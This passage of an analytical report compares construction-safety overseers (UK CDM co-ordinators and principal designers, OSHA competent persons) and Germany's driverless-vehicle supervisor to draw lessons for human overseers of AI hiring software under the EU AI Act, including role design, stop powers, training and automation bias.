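The study also took place during a downturn, which exposed a weakness in the co-ordinator's position. Construction Law's *CDM is money well spent* quotes the finding that contractors, designers and co-ordinators were "not always confident enough to say 'no' to a client". In *Recession has made CDM clients king* (2012), the consultants give examples of the consequences, including work starting before the client had appointed a co-ordinator. Co-ordinators were independent of the designers but not of the client, who chose and paid them. Such independence helps when a designer causes the problem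 but hardly at all when the client does. Designers and contractors had far more control over the work but were no more willing to object.

By 2014 HSE wanted to abolish the co-ordinator role. Its consultation argued that clients often appointed co-ordinators too late and gave them too little resource, and that co-ordinators were "often not well embedded into the pre-construction project team". The impact assessment added that some arrived when little was left for them to do, while others concentrated on making the building easier to construct and neglected the flow of information.

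This case warrants some caution. HSE acknowledged that the criticism came only partly from the evaluation and more clearly from one-to-one conversations with people in the industry. The government also wanted to reduce the cost of regulation, and abolishing the co-ordinator provided most of the package's estimated savings, about £23 million a year. The role's defenders had interests too, since more than 500 of the 1,427 consultation responses came from co-ordinators. But clients were responsible for appointing co-ordinators late and giving them few resources, and changing the role's title would not by itself fix either problem.

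### Why the same role worked at London 2012

The Olympic Delivery Authority, the public body that built the venues for the 2012 Games, used CDM co-ordinators under the same regulations and got much better results. HSE's *London 2012* summarises a study in which researchers held a workshop and interviewed the client's representatives, designers, co-ordinators, contractors and project managers on nine Olympic projects. The researchers rated London significantly above the wider industry on 27 of the 39 factors in their model of what influences safety.

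London's co-ordinators were advisers with no extra legal powers, but their client was unusually keen to hear from them. According to Cedrec's *CDM Regulations implemented successfully*, the Authority emphasised safety from the start and reinforced the message daily. It appointed co-ordinators and contractors in good time, which helped them identify risks early, and brought them together with the designers "early and often". The co-ordinators could therefore give advice while the designers could still change the drawings.

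The Authority commissioned this research into its own project, and few clients have an Olympic budget or face as much public scrutiny. But the Games also had a fixed opening date, so deadlines alone cannot explain why co-ordinators struggled on other projects.

### The principal designer

HSE responded differently to the co-ordinator's troubles, by moving the role inside the project. Since April 2015 the client has had to appoint a principal designer, who, according to the regulations' *Explanatory Note*, must be "a designer with control over the pre-construction phase". The principal designer plans and manages that phase and must ensure that the other designers meet their safety duties. HSE wanted the lead designer, or someone else already on the project, to do this as part of their ordinary work. It also dropped the explicit competence requirements of the 2007 regulations at the same time.

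The role moved only partly into the design team. Morris notes that the legal definition of a designer covers professional advisers, clients and contractors as well as architects. According to Dellar, HSE's position was that the principal designer need not belong to the design team, and some clients preferred the old co-ordinator's independence and made their own arrangements to keep it. HSE had expected some clients to keep using outsiders. It assumed that someone already in the team would do the job on 60% of compliant larger projects in the first year, rising to 80% from the third.

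About two years after the change, Construction Management reported a survey of 310 people in which only 24.5% thought principal designers were following the new rules. "CDM advisers" acting for the design team held the role most often, and in practice they were former co-ordinators. Only 7% chose the principal designer's co-ordination of other designers as something that was working well. However, most respondents worked in safety and only 18 were designers, so the sample was skewed towards the profession whose role HSE had abolished. The lawyer Joanna Mantell also said that architects and engineers were reluctant to do the job and hired an adviser to do it for them, which added cost.

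Later studies are more favourable. In *The design coordination role at the pre-construction stage of construction projects*, Ndekugri, Ankrah and Adaku (2021) drew on 14 focus groups with 89 practitioners and found that clients now rarely failed to appoint anyone, and that late appointments were much less common than under the 2007 regulations. *HSE's Research Paper on the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015* (Desbordes and Moore, 2023) summarises a study with 849 survey respondents. On the particular projects they described, 62% of principal designers were in post by the concept design stage, and 27% arrived later, after designers had taken many key decisions. Some 69% of respondents agreed that the principal designer worked with designers to reduce risks, but only 38% agreed that this happened with the designers of temporary works, the props and supports that hold a structure up during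 construction.

Construction Management's *CDM 2015 'remains fit for purpose', concludes HSE review* reports that HSE's second formal review of the 2015 regulations, more than a decade after they took effect, found that they remained "fit for purpose" and that the roles they created had helped co-ordination. But Gooding, in *CDM a decade on*, says the review also found that many clients still appointed a principal designer just before building began, and that some underqualified people were selling the service cheaply after a short course. Late appointment had also been the main problem with the co-ordinator role, which the principal designer replaced.

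### Inside the work or beside it

The best argument for choosing an overseer who takes part in the work is that they can control it. A lead designer knows about a change as soon as somebody proposes it and can correct the drawing, whereas a co-ordinator had to find out about the change, often from the people who wanted it, and then persuade them to drop it. An engineer from a leading design consultancy told Ndekugri and colleagues that the firm turns down the principal designer's role when somebody else controls the design.

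The case for independence starts from what can happen to safety when the people in control take charge of it. *Performance Barriers*, which draws on the same focus groups, found that when a firm combined the principal designer's role with other work such as design, cost and appearance tended to crowd out safety. The conflict is sharper when the main contractor holds the role, because a contractor that saves money by altering the design also judges whether the alteration is safe. Participants mentioned this arrangement 14 times, more than any other, and mentioned a lead designer doing the job without outside support only four times. (These are mentions in discussion, not counts of projects.)

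But a person outside the work may lack the standing to use their independence. Some project managers kept the principal designer away from the client, and some principal designers knew too little about design to challenge the lead designer. Other principal designers avoided this problem by discussing risks with each designer privately before the review meeting, because designers disliked being corrected in front of colleagues.

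An outsider may also be less independent than they appear, because the firms whose work they check may have appointed them. *Performance Barriers* describes a lawsuit over the design of a slipform rig, a moving mould for casting concrete. The subcontractor and design consultant responsible for the design had appointed another consultant as independent checker, for a fee of £3,978. The design proved defective, and the main contractor replaced the rig at considerable cost.

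None of these evaluations was designed to compare accident rates on similar projects with the two kinds of overseer. The 2015 reform did not isolate the effect of the overseer's position either, because many principal designers were in practice outside consultants. The reform probably led to earlier appointments, but it did much less to make overseers raise objections. Focus group participants still complained that principal designers failed to challenge designs. Under all three roles, the overseer's influence depended heavily on the client, and the London case suggests that a committed client can make even an adviser effective.

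### Line manager, compliance team or outside reviewer

The AI Act lets the deployer decide where the overseer sits in the organisation. The deployer is like the client in construction, because it appoints the overseer, pays them and sets the timetable. The British experience shows what to watch for in each option, but it cannot settle how the deployer should choose.

At the retailer that screens job applicants with bought-in software, the obvious overseer is the head of recruitment, who knows what a good applicant looks like, sees the rankings the same day and can already overrule them. But the head of recruitment also has to fill hundreds of posts before Christmas, and may have recommended the software. Pausing it would mean finding people to read the applications by hand, so even a careful manager might put off a pause until January.

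The retailer's compliance team has no vacancies to fill, and it can compare rejection rates across all the stores, which no individual recruiter sees. But it risks becoming another CDM co-ordinator, involved too late and easy to ignore, if it first hears of the software after the contract is signed and then relies on a monthly summary from the recruitment department. It needs a say before the purchase, when the retailer can still ask the provider for changes or choose another product. It also needs its own access to the system's logs and to applicants' complaints.

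An outside reviewer can bring technical knowledge that the retailer lacks, and doesn't have to worry about offending colleagues. Article 26 does not expressly require the overseer to be an employee, so the retailer could probably assign an individual consultant. But a consultant who visits twice a year cannot stop rejections that happen between visits, and one who depends on the recruitment department for the next contract is in the same position as a safety co-ordinator who depends on a client for work. If the retailer uses an outside reviewer, the board or another body outside recruitment should choose that person and receive the findings directly.

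Since these positions suit different problems, a large deployer would do better to divide the work than to look for one ideal overseer:

| Problem | Best placed to notice it | Action that person needs to be able to take |
|---|---|---|
| The software ranks a strong applicant last | A recruiter who reads the application | Overrule the ranking the same day |
| It ranks a whole group of applicants last | The compliance team, from the totals | Suspend the software without recruitment's agreement |
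| A new version works worse than the old one | An outside reviewer who tests it before release | Report to someone who can refuse the update |

The daily overseer should be an experienced recruiter inside the department, but preferably not the person responsible for how fast it fills vacancies. For oversight work, that recruiter could report to the compliance team, so that they can take an objection there if their own manager rejects it. This reporting line and legal protection both help make it safe to object. The retailer also has to write down who decides what, so that the recruiter and the compliance team don't each leave the oversight to the other.

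The choice should also depend on how fast harm occurs. A surgical robot's overseer has to be in the operating theatre, because a compliance officer who reads the log the next morning is too late to help the patient. Unfair patterns in hiring or lending take longer to appear, so the people who monitor overall results matter more.

A recruitment agency with six staff cannot divide the work like this. Its owner will probably be the overseer and have strong commercial reasons to keep the software running. An occasional outside review may be the only independent check such a firm can afford, and it would be most useful before the owner signs the software contract.

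## Writing the role: duties, presence and the power to stop

Even a well-placed overseer needs to know when to check the system, what to do about a problem, and who takes over when they are away. The US excavation rules specify which events require an inspection and what must be done if it finds a hazard. That makes them a better model for a deployer's job description than "monitor the system", which leaves the rest to the overseer's good sense. But the rules contain one vague phrase, about inspections during the day, and employers have fought OSHA over what it requires.

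### What the excavation standard requires

Paragraph (k) of OSHA's *Specific Excavation Requirements*, at 29 CFR 1926.651, requires a competent person to inspect the excavation, the ground next to it and any protective system on every day when workers are likely to be exposed. The inspections must take place:

- before work starts;
- "as needed throughout the shift";
- after every rainstorm or other event that increases the hazard.

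The competent person looks for signs of a possible cave-in, failing supports, dangerous air and other hazards. If they find any, the exposed workers must leave the area and stay out until the employer has taken the necessary precautions. The rule makes no exception for a tight schedule. It sets a condition for going back in but does not specify who decides that work may resume.

Clark (1991), in *Clarification of Excavation Standards*, a memo to one of OSHA's regional offices, explained how a competent person should respond to conditions in an excavation. OSHA grades soil from Type A, the most stable, to Type C. If Type A or B soil appears to have deteriorated, the competent person must test it by hand and reclassify it. They may skip the test if they downgrade the soil to Type C and the employer protects the trench accordingly. As digging moves into different ground, they must classify the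 new soil too. If an engineer designed the supports, the competent person should report any departure from the design to the engineer, who can work out the correction.

Clark also said that if no competent person is available for the daily inspection, OSHA's inspectors must cite the employer under paragraph (k), whatever the trench's condition.

### Why triggers are easier to enforce

A trigger such as rain gives an inspector a date and an act to look for. If it rained on Tuesday, a competent person should have inspected the trench before anyone went back to work in it. If nobody did, the employer broke the rule, and the inspector does not have to argue about how much monitoring is enough.

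This mattered after a fatal collapse in Dallas in 1984. Capform, a subcontractor building moulds for concrete, had worked for two weeks during a period of frequent rain beside an unsupported wall of earth 25 to 30 feet high. The wall collapsed, killing one employee and injuring another. An earlier version of the standard already required an inspection after every rainstorm. In *Secretary of Labor v. Capform, Inc*, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which reviews OSHA citations, found "no substantial dispute" about any element of Capform's violation of this requirement. Capform's superintendent had been on site daily and must have seen the wet soil, but the rule required more than casual observation.

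Capform replied that it knew nothing about soil and had relied on the general contractor. The first judge accepted this defense, but OSHRC rejected it because Capform could have learned from the rule that rain could weaken the wall, and had never asked the general contractor whether anyone was inspecting the wall. A deployer that leaves monitoring to its software provider could make the same mistake.

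Breaches of general duties are harder to prove. In *Secretary of Labor v. Honey Creek Contracting Company* (OSHRC, 1998), OSHA cited a sewer contractor under a broader rule requiring a safety programme with "frequent and regular" inspections by competent persons. The company had competent persons on site, but OSHA argued that they must have inspected badly because obvious hazards remained. The judge dismissed the charge because OSHA had offered no specific evidence of how often these people inspected, what they did or how competent they were. The judge also refused to read a requirement for "meaningful" inspections into the rule.

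A general duty can be enforced. In OSHRC's *Ed Taylor Construction Co*, the Commission upheld a citation for inadequate inspections under a similar provision. But the agency must prove what an adequate inspection would have been. A trigger specifies when an inspection is due, but it doesn't ensure that the person inspects carefully.

### When the competent person leaves

The excavation standard does not require the competent person to stay on site all day, so the employer has to judge what "as needed throughout the shift" means, and that judgment may have to change within half an hour.

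The project manager was the competent person on a drain-laying job in Boston in March 2001. In *Secretary of Labor v. D'Allessandro Corporation*, Administrative Law Judge Bober found that the manager left at about 8.30 a.m. to take a relative to a medical appointment. The foreman said the trench was then about five feet deep, the depth at which workers generally need protection from cave-ins. When OSHA's inspectors arrived at about nine, it was roughly a foot deeper and two men were working in it outside the one protected section. The manager had told the foreman to shore the trench, but the materials were still in the company's yard.

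The inspectors asked the foreman whether he was the competent person, and he said that the manager was. At the hearing he argued that his long experience qualified him too, though he had never read the excavation standard. Bober rejected this argument and upheld both the inspection charge and the cave-in charge, with a penalty of $2,500 for each. Any inspection the manager made before leaving would have been of a shallower trench.

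#### A doubt that nobody answered

In the case of a 2005 building collapse in Philadelphia, the competent person handled one doubt well but was unavailable when the next arose less than two weeks later. JPC Group was to strengthen the foundations of two buildings by digging under their walls and pouring concrete. According to OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. JPC Group, Inc*, a labourer, Claude Enoch, noticed during a test dig that the stones in one wall had no mortar between them. He called the foreman and competent person, Jeffrey Nicolai, who agreed that the wall looked bad and telephoned the project manager, an engineer. The manager told Nicolai to close the hole and halt the work. A further test confirmed the problem, and the company put off digging under the walls until an engineer could revise the plans.

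In the meantime JPC decided to coat the walls with sprayed concrete, which meant clearing away the soil against them. The judge who first heard the case found that the engineers expected the crew to do this in 20-foot sections, covering each one again before exposing the next. Nicolai had been at the meeting but told the crew only to clear the walls.

On the morning of the collapse he inspected the site, started the work and left after about an hour for another job. The backhoe operator then found the wall "crumbly". The operator said that he stopped and that Enoch told him to wait for Nicolai. No competent person came to look, but the digging went ahead and the rear of the building fell. Enoch and another labourer escaped by running.

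JPC argued that Enoch had been the competent person in Nicolai's absence. Enoch knew the work well, but he could not stop the job without a supervisor's permission, so OSHRC held in 2009 that he did not qualify. It upheld the citation because JPC had let the work continue without having a competent person address its own employees' concerns. The penalty was $2,500. JPC's safety programme was stricter than the law and required the competent person to remain at the excavation whenever employees were in it.

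Referring the doubt upward worked the first time because digging stopped while the engineers considered it. The second time, the backhoe kept digging while the question was waiting for Nicolai. The restart also had a condition, the 20-foot sections, that the workers doing the digging never heard about. A written role should therefore require work to stay stopped while a question is open, and require whoever restarts it to pass on the conditions.

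#### Two sites, one company

Stark Excavating, an Illinois company, had trained its competent persons and given them a daily report form. OSHA still found unprotected workers at two of its sites in the summer of 2008, and only one of the competent persons was away.

At the Champaign site, the superintendent tested the soil, classified it as Type B and had the crew use a trench box, a steel frame that holds back the walls. He then left for about an hour. According to OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Stark Excavating, Inc*, the crew uncovered two utility lines crossing the trench and kept working past them without the box, because it would not fit. When the superintendent returned, he felt the soil, judged by eye that the slopes were safe for firmer Type A ground, and let the work continue. But utility lines are a sign that someone has dug there before, and disturbed soil cannot be Type A. The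 walls stood at 65 to 85 degrees, above the 45-degree limit for Type B.

His absence let the crew change its protection without anyone competent deciding that it was safe. He made the wrong classification after he returned, so his absence does not explain that error. A rule requiring the crew to leave the trench whenever the box no longer fitted would have dealt with the absence, but he would still have needed to know what the utility lines meant. OSHRC treated his error as negligence and upheld a serious violation with a $7,000 penalty. OSHA had sought a wilful violation and $70,000. The violation was of the rule on cave-in protection, not the one on inspections.

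The foreman, who was the competent person at the Peoria site, was present throughout. He recorded Type B soil on the top half of the form but left blank the bottom half, which gave 45 degrees as the steepest slope allowed for that soil. He then stood at the edge for about ten minutes while a labourer worked eight feet down between walls of up to 80 degrees. The Commission found the violation wilful and set the penalty at $60,000, and a federal appeals court upheld that finding in *Stark Excavating, Inc. v. Perez* (Rovner, 2016). The half-finished form had not protected the labourer, but as part of the evidence it made the foreman's failure much easier to prove, because he had the slope limit in front of him when he recorded the soil type.

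Deputies with the same knowledge and authority as the people they replaced would have solved much of the problem in Boston and Philadelphia. OSHA took a similar view of a Florida company, DeWitt Excavating. EHS Today's *Fla. Excavating Co. Cited for Trenching Violations* reports that the trained supervisor left an Orlando site without making sure that someone similarly qualified was in charge. OSHA proposed a $56,000 penalty for that failure alone.

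### Whether people use a written power to stop

Many employers go further than the excavation standard and give every worker the power to stop a job. *Stop Work Authority Roles & Responsibilities*, a policy from the contractor J.J. White Inc., makes employees and subcontractors responsible for stopping work when warranted. Supervisors must honour the request and work to resolve the problem before the job resumes. The wording is clear and rightly puts a duty on the person who receives the request as well as the one who makes it, but it cannot show how often anyone stops a job.

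Research on workers who saw danger and kept quiet gives some reason for doubt. In *Occupational Health and Safety Vulnerability of Recent Immigrants and Refugees*, which drew on focus groups in Canada, most participants said that they did not raise hazards with their employers or were unsure what to do when asked to do something unsafe. They feared being dismissed or, if they were temporary, not being hired again. Some also lacked the language or were too new to the job. In *An Evaluation of Safety Training for a Diverse Disaster Response Workforce*, which examined the clean-up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, workers gave fear of reprisal and managers' lack of emphasis on safety as reasons for working less safely.

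Both studies rely on workers' self-reports, and neither measured the use of a formal stop-work power. A designated overseer also has more standing than a temporary labourer, but the supervisors at Stark had standing and hardly used a related power. In 2006 the company gave them all books of safety tickets and required a written ticket for every violation. OSHRC found that over nearly two years, one area manager wrote six tickets, all in the first month or so, the safety director wrote 27, and no other supervisor wrote any. The superintendent and foreman from the two cited sites said they preferred spoken warnings.

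The foreman's testimony suggests one reason. He told the judge that he usually got into trouble for taking "too much time making sure that ditches are correct". In an earlier ruling in the case, *Secretary of Labor v. Stark Excavating, Inc*, Augustine called the remark troubling because it meant supervisors risked trouble whether or not they took time over safety. On the day of the inspection, the foreman was also hurrying to finish a half-day job because he hoped to win more work from the developer.

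An overseer of hiring software would face similar pressure in the weeks before Christmas. The overseer needs protection from retaliation after a stop, but the written role can also make stopping less of a personal decision. If the document requires a stop at a certain number of errors, the overseer can cite that requirement. The employer should also log every stop, including those that proved unnecessary. If the log has no entries for a year, the employer should find out whether the software worked perfectly or people were afraid to stop it.

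### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, already requires a role of this kind for driverless vehicles. The "technical supervisor" must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it remotely. Section 1f ties the supervisor's duties to particular events. When the vehicle cannot continue on its own and proposes a manoeuvre, the supervisor evaluates the proposal and may approve it. When the vehicle signals that its autonomous driving function should be switched off, the supervisor must switch it off immediately. If the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once and take any steps needed for road safety.

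A 2022 ordinance added a requirement for an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, vehicle or electrical engineering. This is closer to OSHA's "qualified" person than to its "competent" person. Such credentials are easy to check, but an engineer may still be slow to recognise a dangerous manoeuvre on a screen.

The duties are much more precise than the AI Act's "competence, training and authority". However, most of them begin with a signal from the vehicle, so they help least when the vehicle has not detected its own mistake. This weakness matters even more for hiring software, which gives no sign of difficulty when it rejects a good applicant, so its overseer needs triggers from outside the software.

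### A role description for hiring software

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, holds that oversight has to be deliberate, with named people and explicitly allocated tasks. It lists the ways an overseer might intervene: correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, or having the system retrained or redesigned. A role description should specify which of these the overseer can do alone. At the retailer from the previous section, an experienced recruiter could do all of them except have the system retrained or redesigned, which is up to the provider.

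The retailer's document might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the role | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | You oversee the software that ranks and rejects applicants for store jobs. You may reverse any result, and stop the software for one vacancy, one type of job or the whole company. You have two hours a day for this work and no hiring targets. |
| Daily check | Before rejections go out, read 20 of them chosen at random. Decide on each application before you look at the software's ranking. |
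| Extra checks | Check again the same day if the provider changes the software, recruitment adds a type of job or alters the application form, or a recruiter or applicant questions a result. |
| Actions | Correct a wrong result before the applicant hears of it. Stop the software for the affected jobs if you find three wrong rejections in a week's samples, or sooner if you see reason to. Stop it too if compliance reports that one group's shortlisting rate is below four-fifths of another's. You need nobody's permission. Recruiters then read the applications themselves. |
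| Presence | The software holds every rejection for one working day. Answer urgent questions within an hour while it is running. |
| Deputies | Two named deputies have your training and powers. Hand over in writing, with any open questions. If none of you is on duty, no rejections go out. |
| Escalation | Send technical questions to the provider and suspected discrimination to compliance, the same day. The software stays off for the affected jobs until you have an answer. After two working days without one, go to the board member responsible. |
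| Reversing a stop | Only the head of compliance may restart the software, in writing, stating the cause, the correction and any conditions. The head of recruitment may ask for a restart but not order one. Before it takes effect, confirm that every recruiter concerned has the conditions. If you object, the board member decides. |

The extra checks correspond to the inspections that the excavation standard requires after rain. The overseer does not have to watch the screen constantly, because a wrong rejection can wait in the queue during the one-day hold without hurting anyone. A hazard in a trench can injure workers immediately, so the overseer there has to be much closer.

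The limit of three wrong rejections is based on an overseer who reads 100 rejections in a five-day week and recognises every wrong one. If 5% of the software's rejections are wrong, the sample will contain at least three wrong ones in about 88% of weeks. If only 1% are wrong, this will happen in about 8% of weeks. Lowering the limit to two would stop the software in 96% of weeks at the 5% error rate, but also in 26% of weeks at the 1% rate. A retailer that can easily read applications by hand might accept the extra stoppages. An overseer who misses some errors will stop the software less often, so the limit should come down if tests show that the overseer misses many.

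Comparisons between groups need larger numbers of applicants. The four-fifths figure comes from US hiring guidelines, where a lower ratio is a warning sign of discrimination, not proof. If the software shortlists men and women at the same underlying rate of 20%, chance alone would push the ratio below four-fifths about one time in four with 200 applicants of each sex, but almost never with 2,000 of each. The compliance team should combine results from all the stores and wait for enough applications before it reports a ratio, or the overseer will soon learn to ignore the warning.

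Of the role's rules, a head of recruitment is most likely to resist the one on restarting. The retailer should settle any disagreement about it before switching the software on, and work out how many people it would need to read the applications by hand. At the six-person agency, the owner is both overseer and head of recruitment, so nobody else can hold the power to restart. The owner can at least write down the conditions for restarting in advance and have the outside reviewer check afterwards whether each restart met them.

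## Training the overseer

Clear written rules do not help an overseer who does not understand the hazard. Bolton Fencing and Construction, a Colorado contractor with about 50 employees, had a detailed safety manual that required the competent person to test the soil by hand and to stay at an excavation while anyone was inside. The manual also encouraged the competent person to assume the weakest type of soil. Cesar Cordova, a foreman on the company's part of a gas pipeline project, had completed competent-person training, but on a Saturday in December 2010 he did none of these things.

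According to OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Bolton Fencing and Construction, LLC*, Cordova sent two workers into an excavation to clear snow from pipes, then left for a supply yard about two miles away. An OSHA inspector responding to a complaint found the workers inside, with no shoring or sloping to protect them. One wall was eight feet high and the others were at least five. Cordova had not taken any measurements or tested the soil.

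Cordova had thought the ground was safe because it was frozen, and he did not know whether rain or snow affects soil. He also believed the workers were safe because they would be inside only briefly and away from the tallest wall. Before that day he had worked in only two excavations and never in a trench. This site was harder than a basic one because a trench met a wider excavation, and his supervisor, John Myers, thought he had confused the rules for the two. Myers said Cordova needed more experience and a mentor. When the walls were eventually sloped properly, the work took only 15 to 20 minutes.

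Bolton argued that it had no reason to expect a trained foreman to make such a mistake. Judge Sharon Calhoun disagreed in 2012, finding no evidence that the company "ever inquired into Cordova's actual knowledge and comprehension". Under the rule of imputed knowledge, an employer is ordinarily treated as knowing what its supervisor knew or should have known. Calhoun applied this rule and rejected the company's defence of employee misconduct because Bolton had not trained Cordova adequately.

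Cordova's confusion also helped the company. OSHA had charged Bolton with wilful violations and proposed a $49,000 penalty. To prove wilfulness, OSHA had to show that the employer knew it was breaking the law or would not have cared had it known. Calhoun found that Cordova had made an honest mistake, reduced the violation to a serious one and set the penalty at $5,000, when the maximum for a serious violation was $7,000. Other factors also contributed to the reduction. OSHA failed to support its claim at the hearing that Bolton was rushing to meet a deadline, and the company was small, had a clean record and fixed the hazard at once.

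Still, Stark Excavating paid $60,000 for the Peoria trench, where the foreman had the slope limit on the form in front of him. A company deserves more blame when its foreman ignores a rule he understands, but the workers are in the same danger if he never learned it. The difference in penalties also gives employers less financial reason to find out what their overseers have learned.

### What safety training achieves

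A change in Ontario's training rules provided something close to a test of whether better training prevents injuries. The province already required training for construction workers who use fall protection, but the courses varied widely and were often brief. In April 2015 it introduced a standard with at least three hours of theory and three and a half hours of practice. Trainees had to pass a knowledge test and demonstrate their skills. Workers who had already been trained had until October 2017 to take the new course.

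The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, evaluated the change. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Effectiveness of the Ontario Working at Heights Training Standard* (Robson and Mustard, 2019) combined injury claims and training records with surveys of 633 learners, 390 employers and 87 training providers. Learners reported improvement in 10 of 12 safety practices, including staying attached to a safety line at all times. But the 10 labour inspectors interviewed in spring 2017 had seen no change on building sites that they could attribute to the training.

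The Institute for Work & Health's *IWH evaluation of the effectiveness of the Ontario working-at-heights training standard* (2023) reports that Ontario's rate of injuries from falls targeted by the training dropped by 19% between 2012–2014 and 2017–2019. The rate in the other nine provinces, which had not changed their rules, dropped by 6%. If Ontario would otherwise have followed the other provinces, the training cut these injuries by about 14%. General improvements in safety are unlikely to explain the drop, because other falls, such as those on stairs, rose by 12% in Ontario over the same period, according to the Institute's *Worker injuries due to falls from heights declined*. Lynda Robson, who led the research, estimated that the training prevented four deaths and 320 lost-time injuries over three years, according to CLAC's *Working-at-Heights Training Saves Lives* (2023).

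Something else that changed only in Ontario could account for part of the difference, because this was not a randomised trial. The surveyed learners had all trained with one organisation and its partners, and that organisation also took part in the research. Robson and Mustard wrote in 2019 that many people in the field, including some of the project's advisers, found the effect on injuries and deaths disappointing.

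Learners also forgot much of what they had learned. Their average knowledge score rose from 6.8 out of 10 before the course to 9.5 after it, then fell to 7.5 two years later, losing about three-quarters of the gain. They mostly forgot regulations and policy but remembered things they used at work, such as which ladder to choose, and their reported safety practices did not decline. The overseer of a reliable AI system may forget more, because someone who seldom sees an error has little chance to use the training.

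### What the AI literacy duty requires

The AI Act has no equivalent of Ontario's minimum hours or test. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not. It originally required them to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. A November 2025 proposal would have replaced this duty with mere encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

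The final amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, kept a duty but weakened it. Organisations must now take "measures to support the development of AI literacy", suited to what their staff already know, where they use the system and whom it affects. The amended text, which the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* quotes in full, adds that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual. The old wording already required only best efforts, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, slightly exaggerates the difference when it describes a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort.

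The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, says Article 4 requires no standard course, external certificate or AI officer. It recommends keeping records and offering refresher training when systems change. It warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if somebody suffers harm.

An employer could probably satisfy Article 4 with a suitable course and an attendance list, and still know no more about its staff than Bolton knew about Cordova. That will not be enough for overseers of high-risk systems once Article 26's stricter duty applies. Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) proposes a separate level of training for these overseers. They would learn to recognise malfunctions, bias and gradual changes in a particular system's performance, and when to override it. The employer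 would assess their competence, record the assessment, and review it at least once a year or whenever the system changes. These proposals are not law, but they are a sensible reading of Article 26.

### Teaching people to question the machine

Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the bias also comes from a system's design and the conditions of its use, which awareness does not change. Experiments on training partly support this objection, though a few training methods have helped.

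*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes an experiment with 36 final-year school students in Estonia. Each student received one of two texts about ChatGPT, assigned at random. The longer text explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, and took about four minutes to read. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

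Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19% in the other group. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at spotting mistakes. In hiring, an overseer like this would send many sound decisions back for rework. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance.

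Practice worked better in a French school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in which pupils tried out prompts, judged the answers and revised their questions. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information. They accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in a control group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. They were also better at judging whether answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

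The two experiments used different tasks and age groups, so they do not prove that practice beats reading. Clerc and colleagues also assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomly assigning individual pupils, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Their results still suggest that people can become more discerning in two hours if they spend part of the time checking real output.

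Much longer training did not fully protect doctors from faulty AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave physicians error-free or faulty ChatGPT advice on fictitious cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that all 44 had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme and were free to ignore ChatGPT, though about 70% consulted it. Those who received faulty advice scored significantly lower than the others. The programme may still have helped, since there was no untrained group for comparison.

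*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a further trial, which tested changes to the screen. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases, three of which came with seriously wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating of its advice on each case. Three other AI models produced the ratings. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings gave them new information as well as a reason to look harder, so a deployer could not expect the same gain from a general warning on every screen. A deployer using such ratings would also need to check that the rating models do not make the same mistakes as the model they rate.

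Overseers are poor judges of whether their own training has worked. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* studied 185 medical students and found that using AI made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups felt that AI had influenced them, but neither appeared able to tell whether the influence was good or bad.

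### Losing the skill to check

An overseer's skills can also fade after training because the AI does the work. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the 19 doctors in the study had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before its introduction with 648 done without AI afterwards. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

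*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, takes this as evidence that AI substantially reduced the doctors' abilities. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is rightly more cautious. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had lost skill. The centres chose at random which later examinations used AI, but the comparison with the earlier period was not randomised.

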